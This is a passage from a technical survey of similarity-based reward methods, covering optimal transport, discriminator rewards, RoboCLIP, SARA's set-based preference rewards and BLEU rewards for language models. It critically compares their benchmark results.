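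Fu and his co-authors identify another weakness of optimal transport. The transport plan depends on the whole trajectory, so two trajectories that begin with the same steps can receive different rewards for those steps. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and breaking this assumption can make training less stable.

### Rewards from a discriminator

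GAIL, the method of Ho and Ermon, replaces the fixed distance with a discriminator. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. This is the convention of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), whereas Ho and Ermon's original D is high for the learner. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the discriminator to raise the average of log D(s, a) on the expert's data plus the average of log(1 − D(s, a)) on the learner's.
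2. Train the policy on the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

A state-action pair that the discriminator cannot classify has D = 0.5 and receives a reward of 0.69, while one with D = 0.01 receives 0.01. Ho and Ermon show that, with an ideal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions of states and actions, apart from the bonus. This divergence is zero only if the learner visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the expert.

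The reward is much less informative when the two distributions barely overlap. Early in training, the learner often visits states that the expert never visited, so the discriminator can tell the two apart almost perfectly. D and the reward are then both close to 0 for everything the learner does. On the number line, robots stuck at 10 and 100 share no positions with the expert, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence takes its maximum value for both. The average transport cost is 8.5 for the first robot and 98.5 for the second, so a transport reward is still higher for a robot closer to the expert. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the discriminator's signal fades when the learner most needs guidance.

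In an offline trial, Luo and his co-authors compared OTR with ORIL, which trains a network to tell demonstrations from other recordings and uses its output as the reward. With one demonstration and the same training algorithm, OTR's normalised scores on nine robot locomotion datasets totalled 686 and ORIL's totalled 589. With ten demonstrations, the totals were 694 and 618. Both methods had the same human input, so this is fair evidence that a fixed distance, as in OTR, works better than a learned classifier, as in ORIL, when demonstrations are scarce.

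In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) point out that the discriminator also keeps changing, so the same movement can earn different rewards at different times. Their alternative learns a measure of closeness from noisy copies of the demonstrations and freezes it before the policy starts training. On simulated humanoid walking and martial arts, it performed comparably to a leading discriminator method, which suggests that discriminators can work well in practice despite their unstable training.

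Researchers are still trying to fix problems with rewards that come from a discriminator. *PDM* (2026), a study of legged robots, reports that an overconfident discriminator gives the policy rewards so small that noise can hide them. It therefore trains a second policy alongside the first. Frame-by-frame tracking rewards guide the second policy towards the reference motion, and the first policy only has to match the second's changing behaviour.

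*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds nearly the opposite fault in GAIL, whose reward stays positive for nearly random behaviour and so adds noise. The reward function it proposes is close to zero for such behaviour but still distinguishes between moderately good actions. A flat reward for bad behaviour is therefore harmful mainly when all of the learner's behaviour is bad.

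A less confident discriminator does not guarantee a better policy. *TAD* (2026) applied discriminator rewards to a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions as input. A version with several changes reduced the discriminator's saturation, but its 26 per cent success rate was close to that of the supervised starting policy. In a separate run with purely random rewards, the success rate briefly reached 42 per cent during training, so a temporary peak is poor evidence that a learned reward works.

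### One demonstration and a store of recordings

The strongest evidence for closeness rewards comes from offline training, where software labels a large set of recordings by their similarity to one demonstration. Across nine locomotion datasets, Luo et al. report total scores of 692 for policies trained with the true reward, 686 for OTR and 467 for cloning all the recordings, good and bad. Cloning only the best tenth of the recordings scored 666, so much of OTR's advantage may come from telling good recordings from bad ones.

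Dong and colleagues asked how much of the methods' complexity these results require. They tested Min-Dist, optimal transport, TemporalOT and Seg-Match on 23 offline D4RL datasets and nine online Meta-World tasks. Within each comparison, they kept the demonstrations and training algorithm the same and varied the reward, though they also made some adjustments to the reward's scaling and, in one set of runs, to the algorithm's settings. The table shows total normalised scores with implicit Q-learning (IQL), averaged over ten seeds.

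| Datasets | Cloning | True reward | Optimal transport | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | Min-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 454 | 709 | 662 | 695 | 709 | 679 |
| Simulated hand (8) | 129 | 148 | 137 | 140 | 134 | 129 |
| Ant maze (6) | 103 | 390 | 385 | 383 | 384 | 404 |

Summed over all 23 datasets, policies trained on the four similarity rewards scored between 95 and 98 per cent as much as those trained on the true reward, and cloning scored 55 per cent as much. In the ant maze, Min-Dist did slightly better than the true reward, which gives a single point for reaching the goal and so little guidance along the way. Nearly all of cloning's score in the maze came from the two easiest datasets.

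The hand results provide little evidence about any of the rewards. Almost all the points come from one task, twirling a pen, where scores varied by about 20 points between seeds. On the other three tasks, even the true reward produced scores below 4.

Dong and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an optimal transport policy can outperform a Min-Dist policy. They expect the gap to be small when the recordings are mostly bad, when they are mostly good, or when the training algorithm is strong. But the theorem assumes a finite, deterministic environment, and it measures performance by closeness to the demonstration, so it gives no guarantee about the true reward.

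Both Luo's and Dong's teams chose their single demonstration by taking the trajectory with the highest true return in each dataset, then hid the rewards. Luo and his co-authors say they did this for ease of evaluation and that demonstrations could come from elsewhere in practice. But without the true returns, somebody has to find the best of at least a thousand trajectories in a million-step dataset. A person could find it by watching recordings, but that is a form of ranking, which weakens the claim that nobody has to rank anything. The chosen trajectory also comes from the same simulated robot as the other recordings, so it is easier to match than a human's demonstration would be.

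### How much depends on the training algorithm

Earlier papers often tested closeness rewards only with IQL. Dong and colleagues repeated the locomotion experiments with two other offline algorithms, ReBRAC and TD3+BC. ReBRAC penalises departures from the recorded actions both when it trains the policy and when it estimates future rewards. TD3+BC, an older and simpler related algorithm, applies the penalty only when it trains the policy. The researchers also repeated the IQL runs with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two states, instead of cosine distance.

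| Training | True reward | Optimal transport | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | Min-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 709 | 662 | 695 | 709 | 679 |
| ReBRAC, tuned for each reward | 796 | 752 | 759 | 759 | 758 |
| ReBRAC, default settings | 796 | 729 | 731 | 680 | 748 |
| TD3+BC | 683 | 631 | 647 | 599 | 602 |
| IQL, Euclidean distance | 709 | 698 | 660 | 691 | 692 |

Seg-Match has the highest total of the four with IQL but the lowest with default ReBRAC and with TD3+BC. Most of its fall with default ReBRAC comes from HalfCheetah's "medium" dataset, where it scored 2, compared with 43 under IQL and 44 after tuning. With IQL, optimal transport is the weakest of the four when it uses cosine distance and the strongest when it uses Euclidean distance. Bobrin, Buzun and colleagues (2024), in *Align Your Intents*, similarly warn that results from optimal transport can vary drastically with the distance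 function, and they propose learning the distance instead.

Small differences between implementations also matter. Luo's team and Dong's team both combined optimal transport with IQL on the same nine datasets, but Luo's team got a total of 686 and Dong's team got 662. Dong's team had rescaled the states, which they found helpful overall. This 24-point gap is larger than several of the gaps between rewards in the table, so a ranking based on one algorithm and one implementation is weak evidence.

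Whether closeness matches the true reward also depends on the algorithm. With IQL, Seg-Match does as well as the true reward, but with tuned ReBRAC all four rewards fall about 40 points short of it. HalfCheetah accounts for most of that gap. On its "medium" data, the true reward led to a score of 66 and the similarity rewards led to scores between 44 and 51, probably because the best recording there is mediocre and closeness gives no credit for running faster than the demonstrator. ReBRAC seems to make better use of the true reward than IQL does, which would explain why the shortfall doesn't appear with IQL.

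The shortfall was larger on the pen task and the ant maze. Tuned ReBRAC totalled 657 with the true reward, 482 with optimal transport and 473 with Seg-Match, although the results for similarity rewards come from only three seeds. ReBRAC's standard settings for the ant maze failed completely with all four similarity rewards, because they include a discount factor of 0.999, which suits a rare reward at the goal but not one given at every step.

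The tuned scores are also somewhat optimistic. For locomotion, Dong and colleagues tried 25 settings for each reward on each dataset and reported the best score. Someone without the true reward could not choose settings that way. Min-Dist did best of the four rewards with the default settings, which makes it a sensible first choice for offline training when tuning isn't possible.

### Learning without recordings

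In the online experiments the agent had two demonstrations and no other recordings. It trained from scratch for a million steps on each of nine Meta-World tasks, using an algorithm called DrQ-v2 and five seeds. Average success rates were:

- Min-Dist: 0 per cent;
- true reward: 21 per cent;
- optimal transport: 44 per cent;
- Seg-Match: 46 per cent, or 49 per cent after smoothing the rewards over time;
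- TemporalOT: 50 per cent.

Min-Dist failed on every task. Dong and colleagues explain that it gives high rewards for states that resemble an expert state from the wrong stage of the task, such as the starting position. The motionless robot on the number line is an example of this flaw. In offline training, the flaw does little harm because most recordings already show a robot moving and the training algorithm stays close to them.

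They conclude that time order is essential online, but their figures only partly support this. Optimal transport, which ignores order, succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts, only six points fewer than TemporalOT. Seg-Match did better than optimal transport on all nine tasks, but by about one point or less on five of them. The largest improvement, from 0 to 44 per cent, came from requiring the agent to match the whole path instead of any one part of it, and accounting for order added a smaller gain.

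The comparison with the true reward makes all the methods except Min-Dist look better than they are. The true reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so on most tasks the agent trained with it never received any reward. On the two tasks where it did, opening a window and turning a door lock, it succeeded in about 86 per cent of attempts, while the best closeness rewards reached 23 and 67 per cent respectively.

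Training settings also affected online results. When Fu and his co-authors lowered the discount factor for optimal transport from 0.99 to 0.9, average success rose from 28 to 36 per cent. Success rose from 0 to 77 per cent on a basketball task but fell from 54 to 22 per cent on the window task. The quality of the demonstrations probably mattered too. TemporalOT averaged 61 per cent success in Fu's experiments and 50 per cent in Dong's. Dong's team recorded new demonstrations for most tasks and noticed that some were poor.

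### When more demonstrations hurt

Dong and colleagues found that using more demonstrations lowered overall scores for Min-Dist and optimal transport, but not for TemporalOT or Seg-Match. They ran IQL with 1, 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations per offline dataset, labelling each recording against every demonstration separately and keeping the set of labels with the highest total.

Their explanation is that a larger set contains more states from different stages of the task, so a state is more likely to be close to one of them by chance. Time order rules out many of these false matches. The selection method may also have contributed. The demonstrations were the best trajectories by true return, so the twentieth was worse than the first, and a mediocre recording could earn a high reward by closely matching a mediocre demonstration. But all four rewards faced this problem, and only the two without time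 order declined.

Luo and his co-authors instead found that the total locomotion score for optimal transport rose slightly, from 686 with one demonstration to 694 with ten. The decline is therefore not inevitable, and it may depend on the same implementation details that affected the single-demonstration scores.

### Closeness to a video or a sentence

Distances between joint angles require a demonstration from the same kind of robot. RoboCLIP, the 2023 method of Sontakke and his co-authors, relaxed this requirement with a network that had learned to match narrated videos of everyday activities with their descriptions. The network converts a video or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar meanings produce similar embeddings. Let z_v be the embedding of the robot's whole attempt and z_d that of the demonstration. The reward is zero until the last step T, and then

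r_T = z_d · z_v

The dot product is large when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The demonstration can be a video of the robot, a video of a person doing the task elsewhere, or a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer".

On simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on RoboCLIP's reward did two to three times as well as policies from GAIL and a related discriminator method, before any training on the true reward. Each method had one demonstration, and the discriminators had the advantage of seeing the exact state. In a simulated kitchen, the robot trained with RoboCLIP also copied the demonstrator's style. In one demonstration, the demonstrator opened a cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The trained robot copied the twirl but missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

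Several results limit the case for RoboCLIP. On harder tasks the robot sometimes approached the object without finishing the job, and it needed further training on a robot demonstration. Adding more demonstration videos made the results worse, perhaps because a blend of several embeddings need not match any successful attempt. A similar network trained on still images gave no useful signal, probably because a single frame doesn't show movement. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best policy from each training run, and they acknowledge that in real use a person would have to monitor progress instead.

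Visual closeness also depends on what the image network detects. TemporalOT compares images using a network trained on photographs. In one task, the arm copied the expert's movements but left the block behind, because the block was almost the same colour as the table and the network barely detected it.

Later work on video demonstrations has focused on timing. Dong and colleagues describe ORCA, a 2025 method by Huey and colleagues that rewards a robot for covering the states of a demonstration video in the right order, even if its timing differs from the video's. ORCA therefore drops the assumption of equal speed that TemporalOT and Seg-Match share. In their 2026 survey, Zhu and colleagues suggest using distances between learned embeddings to compare complex observations such as images, but warn that a poorly chosen distance, or a matching that ignores time, can still make a transport method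 fail.

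## The case for similarity to a whole set of preferred behaviour

A distance can also be learned from preference labels, without any demonstrations. Similarity as Reward Alignment (SARA), first posted in June 2025, rewards the agent for resembling the preferred clips as a whole set. Rajaram and colleagues, who developed it, argue that even when many labels are wrong, the preferred clips still share a pattern that a network can find. A Bradley–Terry reward model has to fit every comparison separately, so wrong labels may distort its scores.

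### Splitting up the pairs

If a labeller prefers clip A to B and clip C to D, SARA puts A and C in the preferred set and B and D in the other. It keeps no record of which clip beat which. A tie puts both clips in both sets. A wrong label puts both clips in the wrong set, so if there are no ties and 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, 20 per cent of the clips in each set belong in the other. Sun and his co-authors proposed a related method for language models, in which a classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether people preferred it.

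Discarding the pairs loses information. A clip in which Hopper stumbles can be preferred to one in which it falls over immediately, and a good clip can lose to a better one. The preferred set therefore contains some mediocre behaviour even if every label is correct. A Bradley–Terry model handles such pairs well, because each label constrains only the gap between two clips. SARA depends on the winners being better on average than the losers. That is likely when software draws pairs at random from recordings of mixed quality, as in these experiments. It would be much less likely if every pair matched clips of nearly equal quality, because the two sets would be almost the same.

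### How SARA computes a reward

SARA uses two transformers, both small, with a single layer each. Training and scoring work as follows:

1. **Encoding clips.** Each clip has 100 steps of states and actions. The first transformer processes the steps in order and averages the results over time, which gives one vector per clip.
2. **Forming subsets.** The software shuffles the preferred clips and divides them into k subsets, then does the same with the non-preferred clips. The main experiments use k = 2.
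3. **Encoding subsets.** The second transformer combines the clips in a subset, ignoring their order, into a single vector of 16 numbers.
4. **Comparing subsets.** A contrastive loss adjusts both transformers so that subsets from the same set get similar vectors and subsets from opposite sets get different ones. The software forms new random subsets on every pass through the data.
5. **Freezing the target.** After training, the entire preferred set goes through the encoder as one large subset. The resulting vector, z*, stays fixed from then on.
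6. **Scoring behaviour.** The encoder turns a trajectory up to step t into a vector z_t, and the reward is its cosine similarity to the frozen vector.

With k = 2 there are four subset vectors, p₁ and p₂ for the preferred set and n₁ and n₂ for the other. The contrastive loss for p₁ is

loss = −log { exp[cos(p₁, p₂)/τ] / ( exp[cos(p₁, p₂)/τ] + exp[cos(p₁, n₁)/τ] + exp[cos(p₁, n₂)/τ] ) }

The constant τ is 0.1 and controls how sharply the loss changes with small differences. If p₁ and p₂ have a cosine of 0.9, and the cosine between p₁ and each non-preferred vector is 0.8, the loss is about 0.55. If training lowers the second cosine to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002. The other three vectors have losses of the same form.

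The reward at each step is then

r_t = cos(z_t, z*)

The similarity reward always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the gap between two rewards in a Bradley–Terry model has no limit. Like the Preference Transformer's reward, the similarity reward depends on the whole trajectory so far.

An earlier form of the reward also subtracted the similarity to the non-preferred set. On Hopper's "medium-replay" data, the weighting of the two terms made almost no difference. Policies scored 84.7 when the reward measured only closeness to the preferred set, 83.9 when it measured only distance from the non-preferred set, and about 84 with two mixtures of both. The contrastive loss has already pushed the two sets apart, which would explain the similar scores. Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine reward still lacks a full theoretical justification.

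### Why a set can tolerate wrong labels

A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows the idea. Suppose every clip of good hopping has the vector (1, 0), every clip of falling over has the vector (0, 1), and the average of the preferred clips represents the set. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, the average is (0.8, 0.2). The last column gives the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to the same labels.

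| Wrong labels | Set vector | Cosine with good hopping | Cosine with falling | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 20% | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 40% | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

SARA's reward is higher for good hopping than for falling until half the labels are wrong, although the difference shrinks from 0.73 with 20 per cent wrong to 0.28 with 40 per cent wrong. But the Bradley–Terry reward also ranks the two behaviours correctly until then, so averaging alone gives SARA no advantage here.

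Any advantage must come from a feature of real data that the toy example leaves out. Real clips all differ, so a flexible reward model can learn to give a particular bad clip a high score because its label was wrong. SARA's loss compares only whole subsets, and their members keep changing, which probably makes it harder to memorise individual labels. The toy example doesn't show that the network works this way. The second transformer doesn't simply average its inputs, and the encoder learns where to place each clip from the same faulty labels.

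Wrong labels also do far more damage when they all favour one kind of bad behaviour, as in the table, than when they are spread over many kinds. Labellers might, for instance, favour a fast, dramatic lunge that ends in a fall. If the 20 per cent of wrong labels were instead spread evenly over ten kinds of bad behaviour whose vectors are all at right angles to each other, the set vector's cosine would be above 0.99 with good hopping and only about 0.02 with each bad behaviour. The SARA experiments use uniform random errors rather than errors that favour one kind of behaviour, as did most earlier studies, according to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026).

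### The experiments and the three baselines

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on six D4RL datasets, two each for Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged robot) and a robot arm in a kitchen. People familiar with the tasks had compared 500 pairs of clips for each "medium-replay" dataset and 100 pairs for each of the others. The researchers reversed 0, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels at random, left ties unchanged, and trained every method with eight random seeds.

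One baseline is the Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues, who also supplied the Hopper and Walker2d labels. The second, which Rajaram and colleagues built themselves, adds a filter that drops up to 30 per cent of the labels at each training step, choosing those least likely under the reward model. The filter makes this baseline a fairer comparison than a reward model with no protection against noise. Both baselines and SARA train their policies with IQL.

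The remaining baseline works quite differently. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, introduced DPPO, which never computes a reward for the policy to maximise. It trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and uses the predictions to label many more pairs from the recordings. It then trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. The distance d between a policy and a clip is the average difference between the actions in the clip and the actions the policy would take in the same states. Training maximises

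log { exp(−d⁺) / [exp(−d⁺) + exp(−λd⁻)] }

where d⁺ is the distance to the preferred clip and d⁻ the distance to the rejected one. The constant λ is below 1, so the policy loses score if it moves away from both clips by the same amount.

The table gives average normalised scores with the original human labels and with 20 per cent of those labels reversed. The true reward does not depend on labels, so it has one score.

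| Dataset | True reward | Preference Transformer | With filter | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 92 | 74 → 50 | 80 → 63 | 69 → 69 | 85 → 83 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 81 | 90 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 108 → 29 | 80 → 85 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 78 | 74 → 72 | 76 → 74 | 47 → 41 | 78 → 76 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108 | 110 → 109 | 110 → 110 | 109 → 109 | 108 → 108 |
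| Kitchen, partial | 45 | 59 → 59 | 62 → 61 | 40 → 38 | 65 → 64 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 54 | 53 → 45 | 53 → 42 | 44 → 46 | 51 → 49 |
| Average | 76 | 77 → 67 | 75 → 71 | 70 → 55 | 78 → 78 |

SARA's average barely changes when a fifth of the labels are reversed, while the Preference Transformer loses about ten points. With the original labels, SARA leads by only one point, so its main advantage is robustness to label errors.

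SARA did not score highest on every dataset. On Hopper's "medium-expert" data with the original labels, it scored 80, behind DPPO at 108 and the Preference Transformer at 90. It also lost on the "mixed" kitchen data when 40 per cent of the labels were reversed. On Walker2d's "medium-expert" data, all the methods scored within about two points of each other, with or without label errors, so those results are little help in ranking them.

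The Preference Transformer's scores fell by 59 points in total over the six datasets, and 46 of those points came from the two datasets for one robot, Hopper. Scores on Hopper's "medium-expert" data also vary widely between runs and test episodes. SARA's score there had a standard deviation of 48 with the original labels, so its apparent improvement from 80 to 85 after errors were added to them is almost certainly chance.

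Rajaram and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated hand that twirls a pen. They reported these results separately because the methods scored similarly and the results varied widely, with individual episodes scoring from about −4 to 179.

### The 73 per cent drop

When the labels contain errors, DPPO's score falls the most of any baseline, by 73 per cent, from 108 to 29 on Hopper's "medium-expert" data. DPPO has no reward model for the policy to exploit, so this result is weak evidence of how well fitted rewards withstand wrong labels. If anything, DPPO is another closeness method, since it trains the policy to stay near preferred clips. Among the fitted rewards in the table, the Preference Transformer's score falls the most, by about a third, from 74 to 50 on Hopper's "medium-replay" data.

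DPPO's design may explain its collapse. It labels one behaviour in each pair as preferred, however low the predictor's confidence, and then trains the policy on these labels. A small change in the predictor can therefore reverse many of them. An and colleagues say that DPPO does not model label noise or use the predictor's confidence. But DPPO lost only six points on its next worst dataset, so the collapse may depend on something specific to Hopper's "medium-expert" data.

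An early version of the SARA paper reported a mean improvement of 31 per cent over the baselines with 20 per cent errors. That figure averages 18 comparisons, with three baselines on each of six datasets. Leaving out one comparison, in which SARA's score is nearly three times DPPO's, reduces the mean improvement to 21 per cent. Against the filtered Preference Transformer alone, the mean improvement is 11 per cent.

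### Labels with no added errors

In these experiments, "0 per cent" means that the researchers added no errors to the human labels, which may already have contained an unknown number of mistakes. If 10 per cent of the labels were already wrong, reversing a random 20 per cent would leave 26 per cent wrong, because some of the reversals would correct earlier mistakes. The experiments therefore measure how methods respond to additional errors, and SARA's advantage with the original labels could be partly due to existing errors.

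With those human labels, scores differ between implementations by at least as much as SARA's lead. Three teams used the same labels to train the Preference Transformer with IQL on Hopper's "medium-replay" data. Kim's team, which invented the method, reported a score of 85, An's team 60 and Rajaram's team 74. SARA also scored 85. On Walker2d's "medium-replay" data, the three teams reported 71, 43 and 74 for the Preference Transformer, in the same order.

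The scoring rule also makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in use. Rajaram's team tested each policy in ten episodes at regular intervals, kept a running average of the last eight tests, and averaged this over the seeds. They reported the highest value this average reached during training. The averaging reduces the effect of a lucky test, but picking the best moment still requires the true reward. The rule was the same for every method, so it probably affects the comparison less than the absolute scores.

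### Six tasks and 24 results

The researchers used a signed-rank test to check whether SARA's lead over each baseline could be due to chance. They took the difference between the two methods' scores in each of 24 conditions (six tasks at four error rates) and ranked the differences by size. They then tested whether the differences in SARA's favour held more of the high ranks than chance would explain.

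The test assumes that the 24 differences are independent, but the four results for each task share the same recordings and clips, and most of the same labels. If SARA happens to suit the kitchen recordings, the same advantage is counted in all four results from them.

Averaging each task over its four error rates leaves six differences per comparison. The exact two-sided test then gives a p-value of about 0.06 against the Preference Transformer, 0.03 against the filtered version and 0.06 against DPPO. With only six differences, 0.03 is the lowest value the test can produce. The evidence still favours SARA, but much less strongly than 24 independent results would. Even six may overstate the number of independent results, because the tasks involve only three robots.

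Testing more environments would help more than adding error rates. An's team left out the obvious candidate, the ant maze, after finding a bug in how the simulation places the goal, and Rajaram's team did the same. With the bug fixed, leading offline algorithms scored below 12 even when given the true reward. These problems also cast doubt on the maze results in which the Preference Transformer had its largest advantage over simpler reward models.

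### Good policies from bad rewards

A policy's score is an indirect measure of the reward it was trained on, especially in offline training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. These rewards were zero everywhere, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, agents trained on the wrong rewards still did well, and a few outscored agents trained on the true reward.

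The explanation is that offline algorithms tend to stay close to recorded behaviour, and the recordings are biased. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so a policy must stay upright to remain in familiar situations for long. In many of these datasets, longer recordings also have higher returns. The policy can therefore hop well even if the reward contains no information about hopping.

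Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had found the same effect when they replaced the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros or with a constant. Training still produced good policies on many tasks, although scores fell sharply in a maze where the agent travels to random goals.

The effect varies between the datasets in the SARA experiments. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards usually lowered scores on the "medium-replay" data for Hopper and Walker2d, where the recorded behaviour is more varied and a robot can stay upright in many ways. SARA's most informative result is therefore on Hopper's "medium-replay" data, where the quality of the reward matters and SARA kept its score when labels were reversed. The near-identical scores on Walker2d's "medium-expert" data are much less informative. Li and colleagues recommend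 also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to measure how much of its score comes from the recordings alone.

Rajaram and colleagues also compared the learned rewards directly with the true ones, since a policy can succeed despite a bad reward. However, a higher correlation with the true reward did not always produce a better policy. This is probably because correlation counts errors at all steps equally, while offline training depends mainly on the choice between actions in the recordings. A reward can be wrong about behaviour that the policy would avoid anyway and still lead to a good policy. It can also correlate well overall but slightly favour one bad action that the policy then repeats.

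This connection can be loose. When An's team plotted the Preference Transformer's rewards for Hopper against the true rewards, the two matched poorly, yet policies trained on such rewards often hopped reasonably well. But some connection remained. With 200 comparisons of Hopper's "medium-replay" clips, the Preference Transformer led to policies that stood still.

### What the set encoding contributes

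Unlike the Preference Transformer, SARA drops the pairs, encodes clips in sets, uses a contrastive loss and measures reward by cosine similarity. In an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributed, the researchers replaced the set encoding with an encoding of individual clips. They also changed the part of the network that produces the reward, so the result can't separate the effect of the sets on SARA's performance from that of the cosine reward.

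A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the sets better because it changes only the number of subsets. On Hopper's "medium-replay" data, policies scored 84.7 with two subsets per category, 85.0 with three and 84.5 with four. With 16 subsets, each containing far fewer clips, the score fell to 76.8 and its standard deviation rose from 3 to 19. Large subsets therefore seem to make training more reliable. But this experiment used one dataset with no added errors, so it doesn't show that SARA's robustness to wrong labels comes from large subsets.

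A plot of the learned vectors for the same Hopper data offers some evidence about the mechanism. Most preferred and non-preferred clips form separate clusters, but some lie far from both. These tend to have low true rewards, even when people had labelled them as preferred. The encoder apparently does not place every preferred clip near the centre of its set. Rajaram and colleagues suggest dropping such outliers before training a policy to imitate the rest, but have not tested whether this improves the policy.

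### Other robots, added rewards and online training

Because SARA can reward any trajectory its encoder can read, the SARA paper tried to reuse preferences on a different robot. The encoder was trained on comparisons of Hopper clips and then used to reward Walker2d. Hopper has one leg and Walker2d has two, so Hopper's joint angles, velocities and torques were copied to create a second leg that always moved exactly like the first. This is physically unrealistic, because a good walker alternates its legs.

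Policies trained on these transferred rewards still scored only a few points lower than policies trained on Walker2d's own labels. Wrong rewards usually do harm on the "medium-replay" recordings used here, so the transferred rewards probably contained useful information. They may have rewarded little more than staying upright and moving forwards, which both robots need to do.

Another experiment combined SARA with a known task reward in online training. A simulated arm had to reach a target, and the imagined labeller wanted it to move anticlockwise. The preferred set contained only anticlockwise movements towards a large, easy target. The other set contained movements by a policy trained on the task reward alone, which went whichever way was shorter. The movements were not paired, and many were the same in both sets. A new policy, trained on the sum of SARA's reward and the task reward, then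 had to reach a small target. It took the longer anticlockwise route and received somewhat less task reward, whereas a policy trained without SARA's reward went clockwise.

This shows that SARA can learn a style of movement from unpaired examples and apply it to a target that the preferred examples did not include. But the task reward contributed to the result, and the researchers call the experiment a toy. It is also a much easier test than training online on SARA's reward alone, where a policy could find strange movements that happen to have a high cosine with z*. The encoder is frozen, so it can't learn from such movements. Rajaram and colleagues propose updating it with new labels as the policy changes, as Christiano and his co-authors did with their reward model. They leave the use of SARA with language models to future work.

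## The case for reference answers in training language models

Simpler similarity rewards already exist for language models. They compare each response with a reference answer to the same prompt. Supporters argue that good reference answers, once scarce, are now plentiful. Public training sets contain many thousands, some written by people, and strong language models can write more on request. Chang and colleagues, who introduced a reference-based method called BLEUBERI in 2025, collected answers to 50,000 prompts from four leading models for about $350. If closeness to such an answer measures quality well enough, developers need neither new preference labels nor a reward model fitted to them.

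Human preferences still affect this process indirectly, because the companies behind these leading models used preference labels to train them. The argument also depends on how closeness to the reference answer is measured. Researchers have tried counting shared phrases, comparing meanings, training a network to compare responses, and asking a language model to judge.

### Counting shared phrases

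BLEU is a formula from 2002 for grading machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p_n is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each one counts at most as often as the reference contains it. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The factor B penalises short responses. It is 1 if the response is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length / response length). With several references, an n-gram can count at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent.

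Suppose the reference is "There are 3 r's in the word strawberry", which has eight words. The table shows the scores for two other answers, with capitalization ignored.

| | "There are 2 r's in the word strawberry" | "The word strawberry contains 3 r's" |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 7/8 | 5/6 |
| p₂ | 5/7 | 3/5 |
| p₃ | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| p₄ | 2/5 | 0/3 |
| B | 1 | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0 |

The wrong answer scores 0.59 and the right one scores 0. Software often smooths the fractions so that a single zero doesn't make the whole product zero. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except p₁ gives 0.66 and 0.35, so the wrong answer still scores higher. BLEU is therefore a poor reward for mathematics, where one digit can decide whether an answer is right and a correct solution can take many forms. BLEUBERI lists mathematical reasoning and multilingual tasks as weak spots.

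BLEU works better on longer, open-ended answers, because good ones tend to share facts, terms and layout. In one BLEUBERI example, the model must judge whether some financial advice is fraudulent and answer in a structured data format. Two responses correctly call the advice fraudulent, but the one in the required format scores 8.7 out of 100, while the one in plain prose scores 2.7.

To test this more widely, the researchers took 900 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and left out the ties. They checked how often the response with the higher BLEU score was also the one the person had chosen:

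- with one reference from a weak model, 60.9 per cent;
- with five references from different strong models, 74.2 per cent;
- always choosing the longer response, without BLEU, 65.1 per cent.

BLEU with good references agreed with people about as often as the strong reward models in the test did. With a weak reference, BLEU did worse than a rule based only on length. The margin of error for 900 pairs is about three percentage points either way, so both differences from the length rule are probably real.

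### Training on BLEU

Earlier attempts to train on BLEU often failed. In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) explain that the reward is sparse, because only a few word sequences (n-grams) match the reference, and that it can't easily be divided among the words of a response. If each word is rewarded for how much it changes precision, an exact copy of the reference gets its whole reward for the first word and nothing for the rest. They instead represent each word in context as a vector and reward it for being near the vector of the matching word in the closest reference. This gave a more effective training signal than n-grams when a model generated sentences without a prompt.

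BLEUBERI avoids dividing up the score by using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives a response one score as a whole. The model writes several responses to a prompt, eight in this case. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) gives the quantity that determines each response's influence on training:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

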